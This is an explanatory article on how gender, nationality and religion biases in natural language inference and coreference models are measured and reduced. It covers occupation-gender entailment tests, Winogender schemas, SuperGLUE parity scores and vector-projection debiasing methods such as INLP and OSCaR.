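| The baker owns a cabinet. | The woman owns a cabinet. | 0.080 | 0.620 | 0.300 | neutral |

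Net Neutral is (0.238 + 0.306 + 0.460 + 0.620) / 4 = 0.406. Fraction Neutral is 2/4 = 0.5, because neutral is the most probable label in both baker pairs. Only the last pair has a neutral probability above 0.5, so T:0.5 is 1/4 = 0.25. No pair has one above 0.7, so T:0.7 is 0. T:0.5 can never be higher than Fraction Neutral, because a label with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable one.

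### Fewer than half of the answers are neutral

Dev and colleagues trained three NLI models on SNLI, which represented words with GloVe, ELMo and BERT respectively. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers, while ELMo's and BERT's vectors depend on the surrounding words. They used the GloVe and ELMo vectors as input to a decomposable attention model.

| Word representation | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | T:0.5 | T:0.7 | SNLI test accuracy |
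|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.324 | 0.114 | 87.0% |
| ELMo | 0.417 | 0.391 | 0.303 | 0.063 | 88.4% |
| BERT | 0.421 | 0.397 | 0.374 | 0.209 | 90.2% |

All three models were wrong about 60 percent of the time, and picking labels at random would have produced a Fraction Neutral of 0.333. BERT was the most accurate on SNLI but did no better than the other two on the occupation sentences, although it was more often confident when it answered neutral. Dev and colleagues took the gap between the two tests as evidence that ordinary model error can't explain the scores. Anantaprayoon and colleagues later objected that Fraction Neutral counts ordinary errors as bias.

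The GloVe model's most confident mistakes mostly follow stereotypes. It assigned a probability of 0.98 to each of three entailments: that a banker speaking to a crew is a man, that a nurse who can afford a wagon is a lady, and that a librarian who spoke to a consul is a woman. It assigned contradiction a probability of 0.99 when a secretary budgeted for a laptop and the hypothesis named a gentleman, and 0.98 when a mechanic could afford a pig and the hypothesis named a lady. The sixth example, a predicted contradiction between a violinist and a gentleman, is harder to connect to a familiar stereotype. The six pairs use only three of the 27 verbs, so the verb seems to affect the answer even though it's the same in both sentences.

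Some of the difference between male and female words is unrelated to occupations. Dawkins tested a similar GloVe model with the premise "A person prepared a meal". The model gave entailment a probability of 0.929 for "He prepared a meal" but 0.238 for "She prepared a meal", for which it gave neutral 0.687. The difference was smaller for nouns. Over all 1,968 combinations of verb and object, the average probability of neutral was 0.783 for male nouns and 0.945 for female nouns.

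Dawkins calls this marked attribute bias, because the model treats being male as the default and being female as an attribute that needs stating. This default may partly explain why a model infers that a driver is a man. We can separate it from an occupational stereotype by comparing drivers with nurses, but Fraction Neutral doesn't separate them because it averages over all the occupations.

### Nationality and religion

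Dev and colleagues built similar tests for nationality and religion, with a positive or negative adjective in place of the occupation. They paired premises such as "The evil person crashed a car" with hypotheses such as "The French person crashed a car", and neutral is again the right answer. Combining 26 adjectives, 27 verbs, 95 objects and 32 nationalities gives 2,134,080 pairs, and replacing the nationalities with 17 religious groups gives 1,133,730.

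Fraction Neutral was higher for nationality (0.760 for GloVe and 0.776 for ELMo) and religion (0.765 and 0.651) than for gender. But some individual errors were extreme. The GloVe model assigned a probability of 0.97 to the inference that the person in "The dishonest person swapped a cap" was Muslim, and 0.842 to the inference that a rude person visiting a bishop was Uzbekistani.

These results don't show that the models were less biased about nationality than about gender. Dev and colleagues warn that the tests are "not strictly comparable" because the word sets are so different. The sentences also differ in form. In the nationality test, "person" is the subject of both premise and hypothesis, and only the adjective changes.

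Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. For GloVe, T:0.5 is 0.776 on nationality and 0.785 on religion, both higher than the corresponding Fraction Neutral. The definitions make this impossible, so at least one score in each pair must be wrong. The gender scores don't have this problem.

### Subtracting the gender direction

The second half of the paper tests whether changing the word vectors reduces these errors. Dev and colleagues used projection, which removes the part of each vector that lies along an estimated gender direction. For GloVe, the procedure has four steps:

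1. Subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", and scale the result to length 1. This gives the gender direction $v$.
2. For each word vector $w$, multiply it by $v$ number by number and add up the products. The sum, written $\langle w,v\rangle$, is positive if the word leans towards "he" and negative if it leans towards "she".
3. Subtract that component, for every word in the vocabulary:

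$$w'=w-\langle w,v\rangle\,v$$

4. Train the NLI model again on SNLI, using the new vectors.

For example, suppose that the vectors are two-dimensional, with "he" at (4, 5) and "she" at (1, 1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). If "driver" is (5, 0), its component along $v$ is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) from "driver" leaves (3.2, −2.4).

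If "nurse" is (2, −4), its component along the gender direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2. Subtracting −2 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves (3.2, −2.4). The two occupations now have the same vector because, in this example, they differed only along the gender direction. Real GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, so the words would keep their differences in the other 299.

The words "he" and "she" also end up with the same vector, here (0.16, −0.12). This happens in any number of dimensions, because the procedure removes the direction in which the two words differ.

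Dev and colleagues compared their gender direction, which they estimated from only two pronouns, with directions estimated from first names and from a longer list of word pairs such as "father" and "mother". The directions were similar but not identical. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.80 for the names and 0.76 for the word pairs.

### More neutral answers with GloVe

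Removing the gender direction from GloVe raised Fraction Neutral from 0.394 to 0.519, which left about 48 percent of the answers wrong. Net Neutral rose from 0.387 to 0.480, and T:0.7 from 0.114 to 0.297.

Dev and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight random directions in place of the he–she direction, to check whether any damage to the vectors would make a model less sure of itself and more likely to answer neutral. The average Fraction Neutral was 0.405, close to the original score, so the he–she direction clearly matters. But a random direction in 300 dimensions probably carries little information. Removing another meaningful direction, such as the difference between singular and plural, would have been a stricter control.

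Accuracy on the SNLI test set rose from 86.98 to 87.20 percent, which Dev and colleagues present as a slight improvement. But they report in the longer version of the paper that accuracy often varies by up to 0.3 points between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that projection did no measurable harm to general accuracy.

The same method worked for the other two tests, with directions estimated from separate lists of nationalities and religious groups. Fraction Neutral rose from 0.760 to 0.887 on nationality and from 0.765 to 0.894 on religion. For sentences with "rude" in the premise and "Iraqi" in the hypothesis, the average probability of entailment fell from 99.3 to 62.9 percent, and the model still usually inferred that the rude person was Iraqi.

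The experiment changed only the word vectors, so Dev and colleagues conclude that the bias that disappeared had come from those vectors. This fits the idea that the stereotype about drivers comes from general text and not from SNLI. The remaining errors could come from the vectors or from SNLI.

### Why the first layer matters in ELMo and BERT

Projection is harder in ELMo, which produces three layers of vectors. The first layer depends only on the word's characters, and the other two also depend on the sentence.

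Dev and colleagues first tried removing a gender direction from all three of ELMo's layers. They ran a million sentences through ELMo, averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences and found a clear gender direction in each layer. Removing these directions from ELMo's output hardly changed Fraction Neutral, and removing random directions did about as well. They then tried removing the he–she direction from the first layer before ELMo computed the other two, which worked.

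| Where the projection takes place | Fraction Neutral before | After removing the gender direction | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| ELMo, all three layers | 0.391 | 0.419 | 0.412 |
| ELMo, first layer only | 0.391 | 0.502 | 0.402 |
| BERT input vectors, at test time only | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.388 |
| BERT input vectors, during fine-tuning and testing | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.296 |

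Removing the gender direction from ELMo's bottom layer alone works better than removing it from all three layers, probably because of the order of the operations. In the failed three-layer attempt, ELMo computed its upper layers from the original word vectors, so information about the gender associations of "nurse" could spread into other directions before the projection. In the one-layer attempt, the projection came first, so the upper layers never received the component it removed.

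Removing the nationality and religion directions from the first layer of ELMo made the results worse. Fraction Neutral fell from 0.776 to 0.745 on nationality and from 0.651 to 0.572 on religion. Dev and colleagues suggest that the upper layers may reintroduce the bias from context, but they didn't establish the cause. They also tried estimating the directions in other ways, including from the names of countries and religions, without success.

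BERT splits rare words into pieces, such as "ko", "sov" and "ar" for "Kosovar", so Dev and colleagues tested it only for gender. "He" and "she" are whole units in BERT's vocabulary, so they could derive a gender direction from its input vectors. Removing the direction only at test time slightly lowered Fraction Neutral. Removing it before fine-tuning and keeping it out during testing raised the score to 0.526 and left SNLI accuracy unchanged at 90.2 percent. Evidently, the gender component has to be absent during fine-tuning as well as testing.

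In the control for BERT, projecting out random directions lowered Fraction Neutral from 0.397 to 0.296 when the projection was also applied during fine-tuning. Dev and colleagues call the effect of the random projections negligible, but this drop of 0.10 is nearly as large as the 0.13 gain from removing the gender direction. Removing the he–she direction still gave a much higher score than removing random ones, but without repeated runs of the unmodified model, we can't tell how much that model's score varies by chance.

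### Telling a driver from a matriarch

Projection changes the vectors for "man" and "woman" as well as the vector for "driver". A higher Fraction Neutral could therefore mean that the model no longer associates drivers with men, or that it has become worse at telling men from women.

Removing the gender direction can also remove correct gender information. In the OSCaR paper, Dev and colleagues used the premise "A matriarch sold a watch" and the hypothesis "A woman sold a watch". The premise entails the hypothesis because a matriarch is a woman by definition, and a GloVe model gave entailment a probability of 97 percent. Projecting out the gender direction lowered that to 16 percent and raised the probability of neutral to 62 percent.

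To measure this loss, they built a test whose premises state a gender. For example, "The lady bought a bagel" entails "The woman bought a bagel" and contradicts "The man bought a bagel". The test has about 47,000 pairs for each label.

They also proposed OSCaR, a gentler alternative to projection that changes the relation between gender and occupation without deleting gender. It estimates a gender direction from "he" and "she" and an occupation direction from ten job titles. If the two directions aren't perpendicular, a word's position along one gives some information about its position along the other. OSCaR rotates vectors within the plane containing both directions until the occupation direction is perpendicular to the gender direction. This moves words close to the occupation direction most and words close to the gender direction very little, and leaves the part of each vector outside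 the plane unchanged.

The comparison includes two other variants of projection. Hard debiasing skips words that a classifier labels as gendered, and adjusts listed pairs such as "king" and "queen" separately. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect remaining gender information, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process 35 times. The repetition addresses a 2019 finding by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg that words such as "nurse" and "secretary" still cluster together after a single gender direction is removed.

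| Vectors | Method | Fraction Neutral on occupation pairs | Correct entailments | Correct contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | none | 29.6% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| GloVe | projection | 39.7% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| GloVe | hard debiasing | 32.7% | 89.1% | 75.2% |
| GloVe | INLP | 53.9% | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| GloVe | OSCaR | 41.4% | 91.1% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa | none | 32.1% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| RoBERTa | projection | 41.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
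| RoBERTa | hard debiasing | 35.6% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa | INLP | 44.0% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| RoBERTa | OSCaR | 58.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

With GloVe, INLP produced the most neutral answers but did the most damage to valid inferences. OSCaR slightly beat plain projection on all three measures but still lost 13 points on contradictions.

The RoBERTa results are more encouraging. Projection raised Fraction Neutral while the model still recognized nearly every stated gender, so an inability to tell men from women can't explain the improvement. Dev and colleagues applied each method only to RoBERTa's input vectors and let fine-tuning adjust them afterwards. The model could therefore relearn the difference between "man" and "woman" directly from SNLI's contradictions.

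The starting scores are lower than in the earlier paper, where GloVe reached 0.394, partly because the occupation list changed. The training corpus matters more, since Fraction Neutral was only 0.004 for GloVe and 0.002 for RoBERTa when Dev and colleagues trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI. They attribute these low scores to stronger gender associations in MultiNLI, and they used SNLI for their main experiments. But a model that always followed stereotypes and one that answered entailment to every pair would both score near zero, so the score alone can't confirm their explanation.

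### The same answer for both genders

A model can also treat men and women alike and be wrong about both. Dawkins applied INLP to another set of GloVe vectors and retested the premises about a person. The average probability of entailment went from 0.884 to 0.871 for "he" and from 0.314 to 0.867 for "she". The difference had almost disappeared, but the model now inferred both that the person was a man and that the person was a woman.

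None of the ten sets of vectors in that comparison solved the problem, so Dawkins developed a softer projection, which subtracts only part of a vector's component along each of several gender directions. The directions come from the differences between the vectors for 100 female and 100 male first names, and the amount subtracted along each direction depends on how much of the variation among those differences the direction explains. On vectors that another method had already debiased, the softer projection reduced the error for gendered nouns from 0.149 to 0.111, where 0 is a perfect score. Subtracting the full components gave an error of 0.150.

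Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the idea inside BERT. They ran pairs of sentences that differed only in gender through the model and estimated one or two gender directions $g_i$ from the differences between its internal vectors. The projection of a vector $h$ is then

$$h'=h-\sum_i a_i\langle h,g_i\rangle\,g_i$$

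A hard projection sets every $a_i$ to 1, while a soft one sets $a_i$ to the share of the variation that direction $i$ explains, so it removes less along directions that are less clearly about gender. The team tried 74 combinations of settings in BERT's later layers. Some changed only the vector for the whole sentence. Others changed every word's vector in the eleventh of the twelve layers, or that layer's attention mechanism, which mixes information between words.

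For the NLI test, they used 10,824 of the occupation-gender pairs, covering all 164 occupations. Their NLI Fairness Score multiplies two numbers:

$$\eta=\text{accuracy}\times\text{parity}$$

Accuracy is the same as Fraction Neutral. Parity is the share of occupations for which the model's prediction does not depend on gender. The table covers the unmodified model and four of the modified ones.

| Model | Parity | Accuracy | Fairness Score | SNLI accuracy |
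|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unmodified | 0.098 | 0.384 | 0.038 | 88.9% |
| Best result that the paper highlights (layer 11) | 0.811 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 83.7% |
| A milder setting (layer 11 and attention) | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.526 | 85.0% |
| Highest Fairness Score of all | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.917 | 69.7% |
| High parity with low accuracy | 0.939 | 0.078 | 0.073 | 82.0% |

The model in the last row almost always treated men and women alike, but fewer than 8 percent of its answers were neutral, so parity alone isn't enough. The model in the row above was nearly perfect on the occupation sentences, but its SNLI accuracy fell by 19 points, so it would be of little use as an NLI model.

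Dawkins and colleagues count a model as usable if it loses no more than 5 percent of its SNLI accuracy. Their highlighted result slightly exceeds that limit, with a fall of 5.2 percentage points. The milder setting stays within the limit and still raises accuracy on the occupation pairs from 38 to 76 percent. This is well above the 52.6 percent that Dev and colleagues reached by debiasing BERT's input vectors, though the milder setting loses more general accuracy than their method.

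Projecting the gender direction out of BERT's later layers worked, although projecting it out of all of ELMo's layers had not. The results may differ because one team found the gender direction by averaging word vectors over unrelated sentences and the other by comparing matched sentences, but nobody has tested both methods on the same model.

### No agreement with the intrinsic score

Dawkins and colleagues also measured intrinsic bias in each version of BERT, using its built-in ability to judge whether one sentence plausibly follows another. They took the test sentences from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes written by crowdworkers. After "My mother came into the house", for example, BERT judges whether the next sentence could be about cooking and cleaning or about drinking beer and playing pool. The team removed faulty examples and added a copy of each remaining one with the genders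 exchanged, because a sentence's length or vocabulary, rather than the stereotype, might affect BERT's choice.

Across 76 models, the intrinsic bias score and the NLI Fairness Score were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.040, p = 0.73). The setting with the least intrinsic bias reduced it from 0.307 to 0.193, but had a Fairness Score of only 0.379 and an SNLI accuracy of 66.2 percent.

This doesn't prove that intrinsic measures are useless. Most of StereoSet's sentences are about stereotypes unrelated to occupations, so a method could reduce one kind without affecting the other. All 76 models are also variants of a single BERT. But Dawkins found something similar with word vectors in 2021. Five existing intrinsic measures had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.43 with errors on the premises about a person. A developer who wants fewer gender errors in NLI should therefore use an NLI test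 to choose the projection settings.

### Erasing concepts from newer models

Newer methods still use the subtraction from Dev and colleagues. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) applies it to attention heads, the separate units within an attention mechanism. It removes four directions from the output of selected heads and leaves the rest unchanged. Switching off a whole head could also destroy its other functions, such as matching pronouns to the people they refer to.

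The loss of valid gender information also remains a concern. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) separates factual gender, as in "waitress", from stereotypical gender, as in "nurse", and tests how each affects a language model's choice of pronoun. Two established erasure methods, LEACE and SAL, greatly reduced the influence of both. A new method, SPLICE, reduced the influence of stereotypical gender while preserving or strengthening that of factual gender. The same distinction applies to "matriarch" and "driver", though the paper tests pronoun choice rather than inference.

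Other researchers question whether subtracting directions is enough, since a network can also store gender nonlinearly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method for removing such information and tests it on 21,996 GloVe vectors, on biographies labeled with an occupation, and on tweets.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the occupation test itself to large language models. Its method finds the individual numbers in a model's last internal vector that contribute most to biased predictions and fixes them at a constant value, rather than subtracting a direction. Lin and colleagues prompted the models for a label without fine-tuning them for NLI. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had a neutral score of 81.8 percent before the change and 99.1 percent after it. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored only 0.3 percent, and Lin and colleagues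 conclude that it could hardly do the task.

Lin and colleagues used only the first 1,000 pairs of the test. The full version has 11,808 pairs for each occupation, so if the file lists them occupation by occupation, these results cover a single job. The pairs also don't test whether the modified model still recognizes a gender that the premise states. Their question-answering test gives some evidence on this. When the text gave enough information to answer a question about gender, the model's accuracy fell only from 84.6 to 83.1 percent, so the change had not simply made it avoid definite answers.

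## Sentences with two people and one pronoun

The occupation-gender pairs depend on the disputed assumption that neutral is the only right label when the premise is about a nurse and the hypothesis is about a woman. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that avoids this dispute. Each sentence mentions two people and has one pronoun, and readers can tell from common sense who the pronoun refers to, whatever its gender. A model that changes its answer when "she" becomes "he" must therefore be wrong on at least one of the two versions.

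They named the sentences Winogender schemas, after the Winograd schemas, an older set of pronoun puzzles that people find easy and machines found hard. Two of the sentences about a paramedic are:

- The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she knew it was too late.
- The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she was already dead.

"She" refers to the paramedic in the first sentence and the passenger in the second, and the same holds for "he" and "they". Each of the 60 occupations has two templates. The second person is either specific ("the passenger") or "someone", and the pronoun is one of three, which makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. Ten crowdworkers judged each sentence, and 94.9 percent of their 7,200 answers matched the intended ones. The majority answer matched the intended one for all but two sentences, both of which used "they".

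The first systems tested did coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. In half of the templates the pronoun refers to the occupation, so an unbiased and accurate system would choose the occupation 50 percent of the time, whichever pronoun is used.

| System | Answer differs between "she" and "he" | Chooses occupation for "he" | for "she" | for "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
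| Rule-based | 68% | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 28% | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 13% | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The neural system looks the least biased partly because it chose the occupation for most "he" and "she" sentences alike, including many where that was wrong.

All three systems did worse on what Rudinger and colleagues call "gotcha" sentences, in which the right answer goes against the majority gender of the occupation. In one example, a librarian helps a child choose a book "because he liked to encourage reading". This is a gotcha because "he" refers to the librarian, and most librarians are women. When the pronoun was female, the neural system's accuracy fell from 50.8 percent on ordinary sentences to 36.7 percent on gotchas.

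The systems also exaggerated real differences. Such systems used a word list, compiled from web news, to look up the gender of nouns. Women were 38.5 percent of American managers but 5.18 percent of the managers in that list, and the systems identified no managers as women.

### From a pronoun to an entailment

*Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) turned the schemas into NLI pairs. The premise is the original sentence, and the hypothesis is a short sentence, written by hand, that is true if the pronoun refers to one of the two people. The table shows two of the paper's examples, with the pronouns for both versions of each premise.

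| Premise | Hypothesis | Right label for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| The student met with the architect to view **her/his** blueprints for inspiration. | The architect has blueprints. | entailed |
| The appraiser told the buyer that **he/she** had paid too much for the painting. | The appraiser had purchased a painting. | not entailed |

A model that associates architects with men might interpret "her" as referring to the student, and so reject a hypothesis that it accepts when the pronoun is "his".

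There are only two labels, with neutral and contradiction merged into "not entailed". With three labels, annotators would have to decide whether the hypothesis is about the same purchase, because the appraiser might well have bought some other painting.

The set has 464 pairs, too few to train on, so Poliak and colleagues used it only for testing. Their NLI model, InferSent, got 235 pairs right, or 50.65 percent. Always giving the same label would have gotten 232 right. InferSent couldn't do the task, so we can learn little about gender from its answers.

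### Why parity needs accuracy

The test reached a wider audience through SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, introduced after models had overtaken people on an earlier one. They added the NLI version of Winogender as a separate diagnostic and scored it in two ways. One is accuracy. The other is the gender parity score, the share of minimal pairs (two premises that differ only in the pronoun's gender, with the same hypothesis) that get the same answer:

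$$\text{parity}=\frac{\text{pairs with the same answer for both pronouns}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model that answers "entailed" every time has perfect parity and an accuracy of 50 percent.

| System | Accuracy | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of word vectors | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| BERT | 51.7% | 97.8% |
| BERT with extra training on related tasks | 51.4% | 99.4% |
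| People | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Both versions of BERT seem almost free of gender bias if we read only the last column. But the two scores together show how many pairs BERT got entirely wrong. When the answers in a pair differ, exactly one of them is right, because the correct label is the same for both. If $b$ is the share of pairs with two right answers and $d$ the share with differing answers, then

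$$\text{accuracy}=b+\frac{d}{2}$$

For BERT, $d$ is 100 − 97.8 = 2.2 percent, so $b$ is 51.7 − 1.1 = 50.6 percent. BERT was wrong for both genders in the remaining 47.2 percent of pairs, which count as successes in the parity score.

BERT's parity was high because its answers must have hardly depended on the pronoun. Wang and colleagues attribute the high parity to accuracy "near that of random guessing", but that isn't quite the reason, since a model that guessed at random would give matching answers on only half of the pairs.

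A model that scores high on both measures may still be biased. Wang and colleagues and the schemas' designers agree that the test can reveal bias but can't prove its absence, because it covers only occupations and one type of sentence.

### Is the test saturated?

Larger models have almost solved the original sentences, and accuracy on the coreference version rose quickly with model size. *GLaM* (2021) reports 71.7 percent for Google's model of that name, against 64.2 percent for GPT-3. GLaM scored the same on gotcha and ordinary sentences. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) later tested FLAN-T5, a family of models trained to follow instructions, and the two largest scored 97.4 and 97.5.

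Overall SuperGLUE scores are a poor guide to performance on the NLI version, a gender diagnostic that the benchmark's average leaves out. Sam Bowman, who worked on both SNLI and SuperGLUE, said in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* (January 2021) that SuperGLUE could detect little further progress. By October 2022, seven models had scored above the human average, according to the leaderboard in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022). That leaderboard doesn't include the gender diagnostic, so it can't show whether those models had also matched people on it.

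High scores on the original sentences also somewhat overstate the models' ability. Gautam and colleagues found typing errors in the original set and templates that broke the schemas' rules. The pronoun is a subject, like "she", in 89 of the 120 templates and an object, like "him", in only four. Their repaired set, WinoPron, has 120 templates for each of three grammatical cases. The two largest FLAN-T5 models scored lower on WinoPron, at 89.0 and 88.8.

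About half of that drop probably comes from the new mix of cases. The larger model resolved 96.3 percent of subject pronouns but only 78.6 percent of object pronouns. Weighting its results by the original proportions would give about 94 percent. The old templates were probably easier in other ways too, which would explain the rest.

The models of 2026 are several generations newer than FLAN-T5 and may well do better on WinoPron too. Researchers still use the schemas, but increasingly to measure something other than accuracy. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) checks whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On Winogender, GPT-J-6B had the lowest overall error in confidence, but its error was much larger for female pronouns. *GRUFF* (2026) studies German, where articles and nouns also mark gender, and measures how often models link a pronoun to an occupation despite those cues.

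### Fewer errors, a larger share of stereotypes

Parity also doesn't record the direction of an error. A model that attaches "her" to the student and "his" to the architect loses as much parity as one that does the reverse. *WinoGrande* (2019) captures the direction by subtracting accuracy on gotcha sentences from accuracy on the others, separately for male and female pronouns. A positive gap means the model does better when the sentence fits the stereotype.

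In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) used the same distinction to study how bias changes with model size. They fine-tuned eight models from three families on MultiNLI, then on a smaller entailment dataset, and tested them on the NLI version of Winogender. Within each family, the larger models had higher accuracy and parity.

They then sorted the remaining mistakes. A mistake is a gender error if the model gets the other sentence in the minimal pair right. It is stereotypical if it occurs on the gotcha sentence and anti-stereotypical if it occurs on the other. The table shows each kind as a share of all the model's errors.

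| Model | Gender errors | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa large | 32% | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa extra large | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa base | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa large | 22% | 21% | 1% |
| T5 base | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| T5 large | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| T5 3B | 17% | 16% | 1% |

The share of gender errors that follow the stereotype rises with model size in every family. T5's overall share of gender errors hardly changes with size. In the base model, about half of these errors follow the stereotype and half go against it, as we would expect from random mistakes. In the largest model, nearly all of them follow it.

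These figures are proportions of each model's errors, not counts. Suppose that the smallest DeBERTa made 100 errors and the largest made 30. About 17 of the smallest model's errors would be stereotypical, compared with about 12 of the largest's, so a user would see fewer stereotypes from the larger model even though they make up a larger share of its errors. Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models "express more biased behavior", which seems too strong for the NLI results. A more cautious reading is that other errors fall faster than stereotypical ones as models grow. The test is also small, so an accurate model makes few errors, and one or two more could change a share such as 0 percent.

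The stronger evidence that bias grows with model size comes from a fill-in-the-blank test, in which RoBERTa and T5 completed sentences about an unnamed person who "worked as" an engineer, a nurse and so on. The larger models preferred the stereotypical pronoun more strongly. This is compatible with the Winogender result because the two tests provide different amounts of context. The fill-in-the-blank sentences give only the occupation, so a model can rely only on its associations. A Winogender sentence contains enough information to determine the answer, and larger models are better at using it. On this account, larger models still have the association, and it affects their answers when they fail to process the rest of the sentence correctly.

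### What happens with "they"

The original schemas included "they", but the version in SuperGLUE has only male and female pronouns, so it leaves out the pronoun the early systems handled worst. The rule-based system almost never connected "they" with the occupation, and all three systems often failed to connect it with anyone, possibly because they treated it as plural.

*How Conservative are Language Models?* (Brandl, Cui and Søgaard, 2022) repeated the coreference test with a later system and added "xe", a neopronoun, or newly coined pronoun. The system was right for 43.8 percent of the sentences with "he", 42.9 percent with "she", 27.9 percent with "they" and none with "xe".

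The problem barely shows up in ordinary NLI data. Brandl and colleagues replaced the gendered pronouns in 924 English pairs from MultiNLI. The accuracy of XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, was 95.1 percent with the original pronouns, 94.8 percent with "they" and 94.1 percent with "xe". Replacing full stops with exclamation marks changed the results by about as much. They suggest that most NLI pairs don't depend on who a pronoun refers to, so a model can label them correctly without working that out.

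*SweWinogender 2.0*, by Adesam and Bouma, is a Swedish version that restores the neutral pronoun to an inference test whose answers depend on the pronoun. It has 104 templates, each with two hypotheses and three pronouns, "hon" (she), "han" (he) and the gender-neutral "hen", for a total of 624 items. Parity requires the same label for all three pronouns. Random guessing would achieve this for a quarter of the triples, compared with half of the English pairs, so the Swedish and English parity scores aren't directly comparable.

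Models have since become better at handling unfamiliar pronouns. In WinoPron, dedicated coreference systems scored close to chance on "they" and far below it on "xe", while the large FLAN-T5 models did about equally well on all four sets of pronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet exceeded 95 percent accuracy on nearly all neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) also reports almost equal accuracy across pronouns for the latest models, but some of the models it covers still tied particular pronouns to traditional roles, so learning to handle neopronouns evidently doesn't remove stereotypes about occupations.

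It also doesn't show how a model treats nonbinary people. "They" can refer to a nonbinary person or to someone whose gender the speaker doesn't know, and the schemas don't distinguish the two. "They" can also be plural. When an advisor and a student discuss "their future", the future may belong to both, so Gautam and colleagues had to discard such templates. To separate bias from other failures, they count a failure as bias only if the model solves the same two templates with some other pronoun. This method works for any pronoun and doesn't need employment statistics, which usually count only women and men.

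### When the premise has a man and a woman

Winogender premises mention two people but state the gender of at most one. A mixed-gender premise states the gender of both, as in "A man is reading while a woman repairs a bicycle". Photo captions, which SNLI uses as premises, often have this form, so it should matter for models trained on SNLI. Direct tests of NLI models on such premises appear to be very scarce, and neither the occupation-gender pairs nor Winogender can replace them.

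Research on images has a similar gap. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) notes that earlier work on gender bias in COCO, a large collection of captioned photos, took each image's gender from its captions and removed images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. This makes the labels cleaner, but it discards the photos in which a model could attribute one person's action to the other.

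Models will probably make mistakes on these sentences if they rely on shared vocabulary or treat any pair of opposite gender words as a contradiction. The second shortcut could lead a model to reject even the true statement "The woman repairs a bicycle". But both shortcuts would cause errors for men and women alike.

A useful test would need two versions of each premise, with the man's and woman's roles swapped. Suppose a model wrongly credits the man with the repair in 30 of 100 premises where the woman does it, and wrongly credits the woman in 10 of 100 where the man does it. The 20-point gap is evidence of a stereotype about repairs, while 30 errors in each direction would suggest poor parsing. The test should also vary which person comes first and include actions with no strong link to either gender. Premises with two men, one tall and one short, would show how often the model confuses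 two people when gender can't be the reason. Annotators would have to check the labels, as they did for Winogender.

### Couples

Another error is to infer a relationship from the genders of two people. Some Flickr30k annotators described men and women pictured together as lovers, and a model may learn to do the same. The evidence for this so far comes from models that generate text.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) examines how a language model continues a wedding story about a nurse and "her partner". Three other models judged the continuations, giving average scores of 0.992 for a heterosexual couple and 0.007 for a same-sex one. In one continuation, the partner is a man called David. *ProText* (2026), which tests whether models change people's gender when they rewrite a text, contains a clearer error. In the original text, Eli Thompson, whose gender isn't given, cooked dinner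 for "the husband", which GPT changed to "her husband". In another example, the narrator says that Emma broke up with them, and Gemini's summary makes the narrator a man. Such cases and several other kinds of mishandling together made up only 2.2 percent of the data.

These results transfer only partly to NLI. A story usually needs a name and a pronoun for the partner, and choosing the most likely ones isn't a mistake in any single story. An NLI model can answer "neutral", so concluding that the nurse's partner is a man is a mistake.

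An NLI test for this could use three premises: a man and a woman sharing an umbrella, two women sharing one, and two men sharing one. The hypothesis would be that the two people are married, and the correct label is neutral for all three. "Married" is better than "a couple", which can simply mean two people. Bias would show up as more entailment predictions for the man and woman or more contradiction predictions for the other pairs. A fourth premise about a woman and her wife, which entails that they are married, would catch a model that always answers neutral.

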